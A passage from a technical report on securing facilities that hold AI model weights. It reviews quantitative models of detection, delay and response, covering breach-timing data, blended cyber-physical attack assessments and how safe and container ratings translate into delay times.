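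An attack that the detector misses has no detection time until somebody finds it by other means. Records of real breaches give some idea of how long that can take.

### Detection times in breach records

In *When to Invest in Security?* (2017), Farhang and Grossklags looked for real values of all three times in the VERIS Community Database, a collection of 5,856 reports on publicly disclosed breaches up to 2016. They kept the cases that involved hacking or malicious software and counted how many included usable times.

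| Content of the record | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Hacking or malicious software | 1,795 |
| Any timing information beyond the date | 473 |
| Exact time to discovery | 150 |
| Exact time to containment | 59 |
| Exact time to the theft of data | 5 |

The average time to discovery in the 150 cases was about 198 days. A few very long cases, the longest of them six years, pull the average up. Defenders discovered a third of the attacks within 60 days and 72 percent in less than the average time. Farhang and Grossklags also had to leave out records that gave only a unit, such as "minutes", which removed the fastest discoveries. Of the 34 cases they list with times for both discovery and containment, 14 give the discovery time only as "seconds" or "minutes", while the shortest of the 150 exact times is 10 hours. The true average for the reported cases is therefore probably lower than 198 days.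 The data also leave out breaches that nobody has discovered, which would raise the average.

A small share of missed attacks can account for most of the exposure. If a sensor detects nine attacks in ten within 10 seconds and the tenth goes undetected for 198 days, the average detection time is about 20 days. A test with known attacks would give 10 seconds, which is also correct for what it measures.

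The database provides almost no evidence about protection time. In the five cases with exact figures, the first data left 2 days, 2 days, 7 days, 2 weeks and 2 months after the intruder first compromised the system. Four of these cases also have an exact discovery time, and in all four the theft came before the discovery. These figures do not measure the protection time of weights, which runs from the start of the attack until the last necessary piece is taken. The database is also a collection of successful breaches, so it cannot show how often protection outlasted detection and reaction.

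Reaction times are also hard to estimate from the database. It defines containment time as starting when the intruder gets in, so containment time should never be shorter than discovery time, but in many records it is. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that the organisations reported only how long the recovery took. If so, the average containment time of about 10 days in 58 cases (they dropped one outlier of 10 years) is closer to a reaction time. They judged the data insufficient for robust conclusions and turned to theory.

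### A game of checks and resets

In this model, an attacker and a defender compete for control of a system. The attacker launches an attack every t_A days and needs p days to succeed. The defender checks the system every t_D days. If an attack has already succeeded, the check takes d days to reveal it, and the defender then takes r days to reset the system to a safe state. A check made while an attack is still in progress finds nothing. Neither player knows exactly when the other will move, and every attack, check and reset has a cost.

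These rules are harder on the defender than Schwartau's inequality, in which the defender can detect an attack while the barrier still holds. Here detection cannot begin until the barrier has been breached, so the defender cannot interrupt an attack, however long the protection time is. A longer protection time only postpones the loss, and the players compete for the share of time that each controls the system.

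If the defender checks often, the protection time drops out of the result. After an attack succeeds, the next check comes on average t_D/2 days later, and the attacker keeps control for another d + r days. This happens once in every t_A days, so

defender's share = 1 − (t_D/2 + d + r) / t_A.

If an attack comes every 100 days, the defender checks every 10 days, detection takes 2 days and a reset takes 1, the defender controls the system 92 percent of the time. This percentage is the same whether p is 3 days or 6. The formula applies as long as t_D is at most t_A − p − d − r, which guarantees that each reset finishes before the next attack.

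If checks are rare, with t_D at least t_A + p + d + r, the defender's share instead does not depend on detection and reaction times. After a reset, the next attack starts on average t_A/2 days later and takes p days to succeed, so the defender's share is (t_A/2 + p) / t_D. With a check every 200 days, it falls to 26.5 percent. Doubling the protection time from 3 days to 6 raises it only to 28 percent, and a faster reset does not change it.

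The defender has to balance the cost of checks against the time lost to the attacker. For frequent checks, this means minimising t_D/(2t_A) + c_k/t_D, where c_k is the cost of one check in days of control. The minimum is at t_D = √(2 t_A c_k). If a check costs as much as half a day of control, the best interval in the example is 10 days. The formula does not include p, d or r, so a defender who cannot measure protection can still choose a schedule. But the defender needs to know how often attacks come, and that the interval falls in the frequent range, which depends on p.

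A clever attacker also adjusts its schedule to the defender's. Farhang and Grossklags calculate one example with p = 3, d = 10 and r = 1, in arbitrary units. Neither player gains by changing schedule when the attacker attacks every 14.9 units and the defender checks every 28.9. By the formula for rare checks, the defender then controls the system about 36 percent of the time.

The share of time that a defender controls a system is a suitable goal for a web server, which a reset makes useful again after a hijacking, but not for a cluster that holds model weights. A reset can't undo the copying of a file, so a company that controlled its cluster 92 percent of the time could have its weights stolen in the other 8 percent.

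### Layers that slow the attacker down

Lohn (2019), then at RAND, asked in *Defense in Depth* how many layers of defence a network needs when none is perfect. Lohn distinguishes two strategies, blockade and delay. In a blockade, the defender hopes to stop every attacker at some layer. If three independent layers each fail one time in ten, an attacker gets through all three one time in 1,000. But similar layers tend to fail together. If each layer after the first is five times as likely to fail once the layers before it have failed, the attacker's chance of getting through is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 40.

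Time comes in with the delay strategy, which assumes that the attacker will break every layer eventually. The defender meanwhile looks for broken layers and repairs them. Suppose the attacker takes one day to find and break each layer, and the defender takes 10 days on average to detect and repair a broken one. With n layers broken, the attacker breaks one more per day and the defender repairs n/10 per day. The two rates are equal at n = 10, so the defender needs more than 10 layers. In general,

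number of layers > (time to detect and repair one layer) / (time to find and break one layer).

Multiplying both sides by the time to break one layer gives Schwartau's rule again, with the protection time spread over all the layers. In this example the defender is ten times slower than the attacker but still holds off the attack, which Lohn considers a reason for optimism.

The result depends on the attacker leaving evidence, because each broken layer gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion. Lohn also considers attackers who cover their tracks, so that the defender can catch them only while they are working on the current layer. If detection is equally likely at every moment, the chance that an attacker passes n layers unnoticed is

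e^(−n × time per layer / average detection time).

With 11 layers, one day per layer and an average detection time of 10 days, a careful attacker has a e^(−1.1), or 0.33, chance of getting through, although the same 11 layers were just enough against a careless one. Cutting that chance to 5 percent would take 30 layers.

Lohn counts any detection as a success for the defender, even one in the last minute. But if the defender needs 2 days to expel the attacker, the critical detection point comes after 9 of the 11 days, and the attacker's chance of success rises to e^(−0.9), or 0.41. More attackers also raise the risk. If each of ten independent attackers has a 5 percent chance, at least one succeeds 40 percent of the time. The risk is lower if the attackers use the same methods, because whatever stops one will probably stop the others. Lohn offers the equations as a guide to how the factors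 trade off, and cautions that precise values may be impossible to calculate.

### A race between harm and mitigation

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), from Bud Ecosystem, includes a model in which both the attack and its detection take a random time. Harm occurs at an average rate of α per second and detection at a rate of γ per second. The chance of either happening in the next second doesn't depend on how long the wait has been, so both times follow exponential distributions. After detection, the defender needs m seconds to stop the attack (mitigation). The defender prevents the harm if both steps are complete before it would occur.

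The chance of this has two parts. Detection comes before harm with probability γ/(α + γ), since each event is as likely to come first as its share of the combined rate. The harm then has to hold off for another m seconds, which has probability e^(−αm). Multiplying them gives

P(prevention) = γ/(α + γ) × e^(−αm).

The paper's example sets α = 0.02 and γ = 0.10, so harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10. With immediate mitigation, the chance of prevention is 0.10/0.12, or 0.833. If mitigation takes 30 seconds, this chance is multiplied by e^(−0.6), or 0.549, and falls to 0.457. Faster detection can raise the 0.833 to at most 1, so the chance of prevention with a 30-second mitigation cannot exceed 0.549.

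Under the formula, halving the average detection time to 5 seconds raises the chance of prevention from 0.457 to 0.499, while halving the mitigation time to 15 seconds raises it to 0.617.

These rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the exponential distribution. Under that assumption, an attacker who has worked for 40 seconds is no closer to finishing than one who has just begun. That might describe someone guessing passwords at random, but a thief who has copied 80 percent of a file has only 20 percent left. Suppose instead that every attack takes exactly 50 seconds and detection works as before.

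| Mitigation time | Exponential attack time, average 50 s | Attack always takes 50 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.833 | 0.993 |
| 30 s | 0.457 | 0.865 |
| 60 s | 0.251 | 0 |

The average attack time is the same in both columns. With a 30-second mitigation, the defender's chance of success is nearly twice as high when the attack time is fixed, because no attack finishes early. With a 60-second mitigation, the defender still has some chance when attack times are exponentially distributed, because some attacks run long.

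The model also treats the attacker's speed as independent of the defender's actions, whereas the attacker in Sandia's method speeds up once an alarm would come too late to help the guards. It assumes that detection always comes eventually and that mitigation always works. The paper cautions that the race is not a strategic equilibrium, because neither side chooses anything in response to the other.

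### What exposure time can tell a defender

A defender who knows only D and R can calculate the protection time the site needs. If E is 9 minutes and 10 seconds and attacks always take the same time, an attack must take longer than E. The requirement is much higher if attack times are exponentially distributed. Even with instant detection, a 95 percent chance of prevention requires e^(−αm) to be at least 0.95, so the average attack must last about 19.5 times as long as the mitigation. For Schwartau's 9-minute reaction, that is nearly three hours.

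Such a figure gives a tester something definite to look for, and a defender can obtain it without trusting the firewall. It also allows a fair comparison of two versions of the same defence. If a drill shows that a new procedure cuts R from 9 minutes to 4 and leaves everything else unchanged, the defender is better off whatever P is.

Detection and reaction times depend on the attacker as much as protection time does, though. A stealthy intruder lengthens detection, and one who cuts the alarm's connection lengthens reaction, as Schwartau notes in the jewellery-shop example. A company that timed its response to an amateur could not use the result to predict its response to a state agency. Exposure time alone also could not support a certificate that the attacker would fail, because that requires a protection time greater than zero.

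## Models that combine physical intrusion and hacking

Sandia's method analyses the timeline of a break-in and Schwartau's rule that of a hack, but one attacker can combine the two. A data centre's alarms, cameras, door locks and guard radios may all run on computer networks. A hacker who controls one of those networks can lower the chance of detection, remove a door's delay or slow the guards before the break-in starts. A door sensor rated at a 0.9 probability of detection may then provide no detection at all, even though the tests behind the rating were sound.

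Wyss, Sholander and colleagues, in *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, distinguish two kinds of combined attack. In a cyber-enabled physical attack, hacking makes a break-in easier. In a physical-enabled cyber attack, an intruder enters a building to reach a terminal or control room and hacks from there. Their example is a 12-foot wall with a computer-controlled gate. An attacker can have an accomplice boost them over the wall or open the gate remotely, and will choose whichever is more likely to work. Separate teams, whom they call "geeks" and "cops", usually assess and report on the network and the wall, so neither may consider the gate.

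### Two ways to combine the scores

In *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, Gordon and Wyss (2005) tested two methods at Sandia on an invented site with a fence, an entrance portal and a vault. Two networks control some of the site's sensors and barriers. Both methods need a detection probability and a delay for each layer, a response time, a list of what each network controls, and the chance that each network's protection keeps a hacker out. They then use EASI, Sandia's path calculation with variable times, to calculate the chance that guards arrive in time. Gordon and Wyss assumed that guards who arrive in time always win.

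In the Bounding Analysis Approach, a hacker who gets into a network defeats everything it controls. The analyst deletes those sensors and delays from the path, runs EASI on what remains, and calculates

effectiveness = 1 − (1 − P_physical) × (1 − P_cyber).

P_physical is the probability of interruption on the weakened path, and P_cyber is the probability that the network's protection stops the hacker. The attacker has to beat both defenses, so the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances that each defense fails. The analyst repeats this calculation for each network, for both networks together, and for a break-in without hacking. The attack to expect is the one against which protection is least effective.

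The Expected Value Approach keeps every detection and delay element in the model. The analyst multiplies each detection probability and delay that a network controls by P_cyber, the probability that the network stops a hacker, and runs EASI once. For example, if a fence sensor has a detection probability of 0.3 and its network stops one hacker in four, the analyst enters 0.075.

In one of the report's cases, the fence takes 1 minute to cross, the portal 20 and the vault 9. Their detection probabilities are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and the guards take 30 minutes on average to respond. The first network controls the fence's sensor and its delay. With these inputs, EASI gives approximately the following effectiveness when an attacker hacks that network. The last column adds a case that Gordon and Wyss did not calculate.

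| P_cyber | Break-in without hacking | Bounding approach | Expected value approach | Hack first, break in even if the hack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under the bounding approach, the attacker hacks first only if P_cyber is below about 0.13. Above that, the hack is so likely to fail that a purely physical break-in is the better choice. Gordon and Wyss found a similar switch across their test cases. Hacking was worthwhile only when the network was weak and controlled something whose loss greatly helped the intruder. It added nothing if the sensors on every layer were already poor.

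They preferred the bounding approach because it shows where the attacker switches and how much a site depends on each part. An owner can then avoid spending money on protecting a sensor whose loss changes little. The expected value approach can rank networks by how attractive they are to a hacker, but it always makes a combined attack look easier than a plain one, however strong the network.

It also averages two situations that never occur together. Suppose a network controls the lock on the 10-minute vault from the first section, the guards are 7 minutes away, and P_cyber is 0.8. The average delay is 8 minutes, which implies that the guards always arrive in time, but the actual delay is 10 minutes in 80% of cases and zero in the other 20%. If P_cyber is 0.5, the average is 5 minutes, which implies that the guards always arrive late, although they would arrive in time in half of cases.

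The preferred method also has a weakness. Its formula counts a failed hack as a failed attack but, as Wyss and colleagues note, the attacker can still try a purely physical break-in. If nobody noticed the hack, the attacker is no worse off for having tried it. At a P_cyber of 0.25, the bounding approach rates the site at 0.22, the score for a plain break-in, but the score is only 0.12 against a thief who tries the hack first and then breaks in whether or not it works. The method therefore does not give a lower bound on protection, despite its name. An analyst can fix this by adding the fallback as another path, and should do so for a cluster whose systems accept remote connections.

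Neither method includes a way to estimate P_cyber. Gordon and Wyss used values from 0.1 to 0.9 and called them arbitrary. They used formulas to set the chances of hacking the second network and of hacking both, and had to change one formula when it made hacking both networks more likely than hacking the second alone. For real sites, Wyss and colleagues compare the attacker's skill, stealth, patience, access, commitment and numbers with the network's defences, such as passwords, encryption and monitoring. They then use a table of rules written by experts to get a range for the hacker's chance of success.

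*Risk Assessment for Physical and Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructures* (Depoy, Phelan and colleagues, 2005) describes the wider Sandia method, which also accounts for a site's ability to recover from a successful attack before serious harm follows, though this does not help the owner of stolen weights.

### PACRAT

*Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) presented a prototype called the Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool, or PACRAT. The team worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, and started from ATLAS, an existing program for physical sites. PACRAT puts rooms and network zones on one map. An area can be a hallway, a server room or a level of access permission, and safeguards are placed on the connections between areas. Each safeguard has a delay and a detection probability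 for an attacker in a hurry, and a separate pair for a stealthy one.

The program simulates many attacks. The attacker moves stealthily until a safeguard detects the intrusion, then hurries to finish before the response time runs out. The analyst does not choose the route, so the simulation can find routes that nobody thought of. To represent an insider, the analyst starts the attacker further inside the site.

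A compromised safeguard is one whose performance values change during the attack. The analyst assigns an action to an area, and an attacker who reaches that area triggers the action. For example, an attacker who reaches the server that manages door access can weaken every password-controlled lock in the building at once. *Using Discrete Event Simulation to Model Attacker Interactions* (Perkins and Muller, 2015) extends the method so that a breached safeguard loses a set percentage of its performance for the rest of the attack. This is more flexible than Sandia's approach of deleting the safeguard, but the analyst has to supply the percentage.

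Perkins and Muller also distinguish two kinds of response. An alarm on a door sends guards, while an alarm on the network leads defenders to close the affected connections. The two responses may run at very different speeds. *Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise* (Erdman, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a live exercise in which the physical security team detected the attack about 75 minutes before the network team did. Erdman and colleagues call the result anecdotal because they ran only one scenario. The guards also worked around the clock, while the network staff worked only in office hours.

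MacDonald and colleagues first modelled an electrical substation, where the attacker had to open a switch by hand or by computer. They then modelled the theft of an object, in which the attacker also had to get out. One system they evaluated was much more secure than its operators had assumed, because its alarms and door controls were separate.

They call the safeguard values they print "notional". They give a firewall on a computer, a two-factor login and a program that checks devices before they join the network the same detection probability, 0.25 for both hurried and stealthy attackers, and the same delays, 6 for the hurried attacker and 3 for the stealthy one. Three such different controls are unlikely to perform identically. The values also make the hurried attacker slower than the stealthy one, the reverse of what Perkins and Muller expect.

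In an earlier paper of the same title, MacDonald, Key and colleagues (2011) planned to build databases of measured performance for network safeguards. The 2013 paper still lists performance testing as future work, along with modeling teams of attackers, responses that vary with the alarm, and the consequences of an attack.

### Models of reactors since 2020

*Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system under a cyber-physical attack* (Tavares, Albuquerque and Giozza, 2022) applies EASI to an invented research reactor with 36 adversary paths. In its scenario, hackers disable the cameras around the reactor's double fence, which lowers the probability of detection there from 0.8 to 0.02 and the security system's effectiveness from 90 percent to 54 percent. The infrared sensors in the fence still work, so the 0.02 figure in effect assumes that guards ignore an alarm they cannot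 check on camera. The paper's probability of neutralization, 0.99, is for 12 guards, but the site has 10.

Sandia has moved to simulated battles. In *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling*, Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues (2025) modeled six armed attackers raiding a hypothetical small reactor protected by fence sensors, cameras, door sensors and motion detectors. They ran 600 attacks for each of the 16 combinations of working and disabled detection systems. The defenders won 97.8 percent of the time when all four systems worked and 16.2 percent when all four were disabled.

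The simulated guards still won at least 97 percent of the time after losing any one system, but only 65 percent after losing both the cameras and the fence sensors. An analyst who disabled only one system at a time would have concluded that none of them was important. Maccarone and colleagues recommend putting the cameras and the fence sensors in separate network zones, so that one intrusion cannot disable both. The guards won slightly more often without door sensors, 99.5 percent of the time, probably because door alarms made them rush into exposed positions.

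The simulation covers only attacks on detection. *Cyber-Physical Blended Attacks* (Moosir, 2024) also covers attacks on delay and response, using a model of a microreactor. Losing door readers or fence sensors had the least effect, losing cameras had a moderate effect, and losing vehicle barriers or remotely operated weapons had the most. This ranking is consistent with the simulated battles, in which losing a single sensor had a small effect.

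In tabletop exercises, experts play out the attack instead. Evans, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities*, tried four scenarios in which hacking delayed detection, and the defenders won all four. Evans and colleagues do not consider the evaluation conclusive. The guards usually learned of the attack when the attackers began shooting at their towers. A thief stealing model weights has no reason to shoot at anyone, so a data centre could not count on gunfire to alert its guards.

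*Cyber-Physical Attack* (Hahn, April 2026) reported on three reactor designs. At one, the attackers won if hackers disabled certain pairs of systems, but not if they disabled a single system. At a conventional design, the attackers lost even when they entered the building undetected, because their tasks took about 5,000 seconds. Hahn's team considered only the effects of hacking, saying that its likelihood and success "can't be quantitatively assessed". Gordon and Wyss had used arbitrary numbers for these in 2005.

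### A model for data centres

An older model applies directly to data centres and turns the combination round, so that an alarm in the building triggers a defence on the computers. Szefer, Jamkhedkar and colleagues (2014), in *Cyber Defenses for Physical Attacks and Insider Threats in Cloud Computing*, propose moving, encrypting or erasing data before an intruder reaches the server. The time available is

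T = the smallest value, over all people and paths, of (time to run the distance + time to clear the obstacles).

A defence is fast enough if it takes less than T. Szefer and colleagues measured how long defences take on real machines. Moving a busy virtual machine with 1 gigabyte of memory took 7 to 9 seconds over a link of 1 gigabit per second. For a machine with 15 gigabytes of memory, encryption took about 7 seconds with suitable hardware, and erasure took 2.4 seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, moving a terabyte of weights would take more than two hours, so erasure is the realistic choice for a cluster, provided the owner has another copy. The model assumes that the sensors work correctly. A hacker who blocked their alarms would prevent the erasure, and one who faked an alarm could shut down the service.

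British guidance gives a reason to doubt that delay is the right measure for this kind of theft, but that reason applies less to model weights than to other secrets. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, advises owners to detect and delay forced entry, but to concentrate on barriers, access control and detection close to the asset when the threat is espionage. Many spies fail if the owner discovers the theft, even a month later, because the owner can change the stolen plan or code. A thief with a complete copy of the weights still has a working model after the theft is discovered, so delay remains useful if somebody notices the intruder in time.

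### Which inputs anyone has measured

| Model | Physical delay and detection | Success of the hack | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Wyss | Invented | Arbitrary values | Assumed, 30 minutes |
| MacDonald and colleagues | Notional | Notional delay and detection values | Set by the analyst |
| Tavares and colleagues | Textbook tables | Assumed certain | Assumed, 150 seconds |
| Maccarone and colleagues | Simulated on an invented site | Assumed certain | Simulated, with assumed decision times |
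| Szefer and colleagues | Calculated from floor plans | Not included | Measured on test servers |

The table has no measured value for the success of a hack. An analyst can do without one by setting P_cyber to zero and checking what protection is left. Gordon and Wyss's site has none left if both networks are compromised, because together they control every sensor. At Maccarone and colleagues' reactor, the defenders still win 16 percent of the time, and in Hahn's conventional design, the long task times protect the reactor.

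That worst case is useful only while the attacker still has to do something physical, such as walk to the vault after hacking the door locks. An attacker who controls the machines that hold the weights may be able to copy them without visiting the site. The calculation for a cluster therefore has to treat the network that runs the building and the network that carries the weights separately, and it works only if breaking into the first does not give access to the second.

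## How the delay of doors, walls and safes is tested

Testers can measure the delay of a steel barrier by attacking a sample with tools and timing the work, which is why Schwartau used safes as his example of measurable protection. The result depends on who attacks, which tools they may use, which parts of the attack are timed and how large an opening counts as entry. Standards bodies set different rules on these points, so two barriers with a 10-minute rating may delay the same thief for quite different lengths of time.

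### How a European safe gets its grade

The European standard EN 1143-1 covers safes, cash-machine safes and strongrooms. Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, and BSI's *Secure storage units* (2012) lists the British version of that edition as withdrawn since May 2019. In the test, a leader plans the attack, a timekeeper runs the clock, and operatives do the cutting, with at most two people working on the safe at once. The team studies the manufacturer's drawings and material specifications, may run exploratory tests, and must choose the tools and plan it expects to give the lowest result. The test therefore assumes an attacker who knows the design, as Sandia's path analysis does.

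The clock starts when a tool touches the safe and stops when contact ends. Freeing a stuck tool counts as working time, but clearing debris, inspecting the damage or waiting for smoke to disperse does not. The team has partial access when a test block, such as a cylinder 125 millimetres across, passes through the hole. It has complete access when a block about 350 millimetres across passes through, or when the door is open.

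The laboratory then converts the working time into resistance units:

resistance value = (total working minutes × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values.

A tool has a high coefficient if its noise, smoke or fumes make detection more likely. Its basic value reflects how hard it is to obtain, transport and operate. To earn Grade I, a safe must score at least 30 units for partial access and 50 for complete access. Grade X requires at least 900 and 1,350.

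An analyst can't enter a resistance grade into a timeline, because grades are based on resistance units, which depend on the tool as well as the working time. Suppose one tool has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 20, and a quieter one has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 10 (the figures are invented). Sixteen minutes with the first tool give 16 × 10 + 20 = 180 units, and 34 minutes with the second give 34 × 5 + 10 = 180. Both results meet the complete-access requirement for Grade IV, although the second attack takes more than twice as long. The analyst needs the laboratory's test record, which lists the working times.

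The coefficient can also lead to double counting, because it credits a safe for forcing the thief to make noise, while path analysis already includes a separate probability of detection for each barrier. In an empty building where nobody can hear the drill, the noise does not help the defender.

### Minutes and man-minutes

Many American safes carry a class from UL 687, a standard of the testing organisation UL. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) lists classes such as TL-15 and TL-30 for resistance to tools, TRTL-30 for torches and tools, and TXTL-60X6 for torches, explosives and tools. The number right after the hyphen is the working time in minutes. Testers attack the door and body of safes with the suffix X6, but only the door and front face of TL-15, TL-30 and TRTL-30 safes. An analyst therefore cannot assume a 30-minute delay if an adversary goes through the side of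 a TL-30 safe.

According to the safe dealer Dean Safe, the clock runs only while the testers are using a tool on the safe, and stops if they have to replace a broken drill bit. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes a two-person test team. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* defines entry for TL-15 and TL-30 as opening the door or making a hole of six square inches, less than a third of the cross-section of the 125-millimetre cylinder in the European test.

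The US General Services Administration (GSA) approves the containers the government uses to store classified papers. GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5* (2004) sets out the test for cabinets that hold computers. No more than two testers may work at once. Their tools must fit in two bags and weigh no more than 150 pounds in total, and the rules exclude explosives and several kinds of high-temperature cutting equipment. The clock starts when the testers pick up their equipment to approach the cabinet. It keeps running while they change or repair tools, and stops only for rest and safety precautions. A gap of any size counts as entry if someone could take material out through it.

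A Class 5 cabinet has to withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry. If a man-minute is one person working for one minute, two people use up the 10 in 5 minutes. *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, from the US defence department's lock programme, lists the requirement in a table as "10 minutes forced entry". An analyst who used that figure for a crew of two would assume 10 minutes of delay instead of 5.

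| | UL 687, TL-30 | EN 1143-1, safes | GSA Class 5, forced entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working at once | 2 | 2 | 2 at most |
| Clock runs | While a tool attacks | While a tool touches the safe | From picking up the tools, except for rest and safety |
| Entry | Open door, or hole of 6 square inches | Hole for a 125 mm cylinder (partial) or a 350 mm cylinder or open door (complete) | Any gap through which material can come out |
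| Requirement | 30 minutes | 30 to 1,350 resistance units, depending on grade and access | 10 man-minutes |

Suppose two testers open a safe's door in 12 minutes, with their tools touching it for 5 of them. Under the UL rules the attack took 5 minutes, so the safe fails even TL-15. Under the GSA rules it took 24 man-minutes, so the safe passes on forced entry. If the testers used the first invented tool above, the European score would be 5 × 10 + 20 = 70 units, which meets the complete-access requirement for Grade I but not the 80 units required for Grade II.

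### Forced, covert and surreptitious entry

GSA also sets minimum times for two kinds of entry used by attackers who want to hide the break-in. Forced entry leaves damage that anyone using the cabinet would notice. Covert entry also does damage, but the intruder can repair it well enough to fool the user, though not a qualified inspector. Surreptitious entry, for example by working out the combination, leaves nothing the inspector would find. A Class 5 cabinet must resist covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours.

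The classes differ in whether they assume the attacker needs the theft to go unnoticed. Class 6, which agencies typically use for documents, has the same covert and surreptitious times as Class 5 but no forced-entry requirement. That suits a plan or code that the owner can change after discovering a theft. Class 5-W, for weapons, has only a forced-entry requirement, of 10 minutes, because a stolen rifle still works after the theft is discovered. Stolen weights also keep working after discovery, so a Class 6 container would be a poor choice for a drive that holds them.

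Two people would use up the 20 man-hours in 10 hours, well within an unattended weekend, so US rules combine the containers with other controls, such as intrusion alarms.

A rating may also not cover picking or manipulating the lock. EN 1143-1 forbids testers to do either, and a separate standard, EN 1300, covers locks. A Grade I safe needs one Class A lock and a Grade X safe needs two Class C locks, but the resistance value applies only to a thief who breaks through the metal. A thief who opens the lock quietly may not set off an alarm.

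### Repeated tests and old ratings

EN 1143-1 states that test results and their repeatability depend on the skill of the testing team. It also states that real burglaries are expected to take considerably longer than tests, depending on the criminal, the conditions and the tools at hand. An AI company can rely less on this extra time than a jeweller can, because its attacker may have rehearsed on the same model of safe.

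A grade can be based on very few attacks. The European minimum for a free-standing safe is one attack for partial access and one for complete access, with extra attacks if some area looks weaker. GSA asks manufacturers for two samples. If a laboratory attacks two identical cabinets in the same way and both hold for the required time, then, with no prior opinion about the cabinet, there is a 5 percent chance that fewer than 37 percent of such cabinets would hold. To be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent would hold, the laboratory would need 28 successes in a row, and forced-entry tests tend to ruin the sample.

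Repeated tests disagreed in one public case. In September 2017, GSA removed Fedsafes from its list of approved products because periodic re-evaluations of its Class 5 cabinet had produced recurring inconsistent results, which the company failed to resolve. The DoD Lock Program does not report the test times, so the cabinets may have fallen short by seconds or by minutes. GSA did not withdraw approval from the cabinets it had already approved, which are still labelled with a rating of 10 man-minutes. ISOO (2026), the US office that oversees the protection of classified information, allows them to stay in use until the end-of-service date for their class.

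New tools can make a rating obsolete, and GSA's 2004 specification commits the government to test approved cabinets continually. If testers develop a new way in "within the framework of the specification", GSA removes the cabinet from the list until the manufacturer has changed the design and the cabinet has passed again. A federal specification for modular vaults, *AA-V-2737*, has the same clause. A tool that the test rules exclude could therefore defeat every approved cabinet without triggering the clause.

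The effect of a tool outside the basic test can be large. EN 1143-1 has an optional explosives test, in which the laboratory sets off a charge and then measures the remaining resistance to tools. A Grade VIII strongroom needs 825 units in the ordinary test but only 41 after the explosion, and a Grade XIII strongroom needs 4,500 and 225, a drop of 95 percent in both cases. A strongroom without the optional explosives designation has no rating for its resistance after an explosion.

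The US government is withdrawing approval from all containers and vault doors it approved before 1989, mainly because of their age and condition rather than new tools. ISOO's notice of August 2026 cites age, wear, breakage and missing spare parts. Slides by GSA (2021) also list security problems with old steel and hard-plate designs and mechanical combination locks. Neither source gives tested times for the old equipment, so it is unclear how much delay the government thinks has been lost.

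Class 5 and 6 filing cabinets lose approval in October 2028. Vault doors were originally due to lose it on the same date, but the government extended their approval to October 2035. A door made in 1963 could by then have been in approved use for 72 years. A certificate for a cluster would need to expire much sooner, and to end early if a specified event occurred, such as the appearance of a new tool.

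### Delay figures in path software

Path software needs a delay time for every barrier, including ordinary walls and doors that no safe standard covers. Sandia supplies some of these figures in libraries. The PANL program contains representative delay times and detection probabilities for typical barriers and sensors, so a student can run a full analysis without testing anything. However, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* says analysts must use values from the site itself to get accurate results for it. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) lists an Access Delay Knowledge-Based System and EASI among the tools for path analysis.

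A rating means only that a barrier held for at least a certain time against particular testers, whereas EASI requires an average delay and a standard deviation. Entering the rated time as the average is cautious if real attackers are slower than the testers, and too optimistic if they are faster or use better tools. The standard deviation is a guess unless the laboratory has repeated the attack several times and shares the results.

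Cipiti, Parks and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility*, show how much of an attack's time a single barrier can take up. They simulate a nuclear plant that keeps its material in a basement vault, where the confined space limits the size of any explosive charge. When outsiders attack without help, they start work on the vault after about 1 minute and finish at minute 10. When an insider has already moved the material out of the vault to a more convenient place, the attackers have it within 6 minutes and 50 seconds. The calculated probability of interruption is 0.99 in both cases, but the guards do much worse against the attack with inside help.

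### Rated containers for servers

A company could put some of its servers behind a rated barrier today. The DoD Lock Program's *Information Processing System (IPS) Containers* describes modified Class 5 cabinets in which servers and encryption equipment can run unattended with the door locked. The cabinets have a standard rack, cooling, and a protected opening for cables. GSA last updated its list of approved models in April 2026. According to GSA (2026), nine manufacturers may sell approved containers and vault doors, and agencies and federal contractors must order through the government's supply system.

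Size and heat limit what these cabinets can hold. The smallest on a government product sheet, *Class 5*, has room for 13 rack units, or just under 23 inches of equipment. Will-Burt's *Class 5 IPS Information Processing System Containers* lists a heat exchanger with a capacity of 5,100 BTU per hour, about 1.5 kilowatts. That is enough to cool two of Nvidia's H100s, AI chips from 2022 that can draw 700 watts each. Buyers can specify stronger cooling, but a cluster of thousands of chips would not fit into cabinets like these. They are better suited to storage drives with a saved copy of the weights, or to the equipment that holds the encryption keys.

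The thieves in the earlier example need 240 seconds to break into a cage and 60 to remove the drives, while the guards need 320 to respond. In a variation, the drives are inside a Class 5 cabinet in the cage, and the cabinet has its own sensor, which reacts at first touch.

| Assumed delay of the cabinet | Time left at the cabinet's sensor | Margin there | Time left at the cage's sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
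| 600 s (misreading the rating as 10 minutes) | 660 s | +340 s | 900 s |
| 300 s (two thieves, 10 man-minutes) | 360 s | +40 s | 600 s |
| 200 s (three thieves, if they can share the work) | 260 s | −60 s | 500 s |

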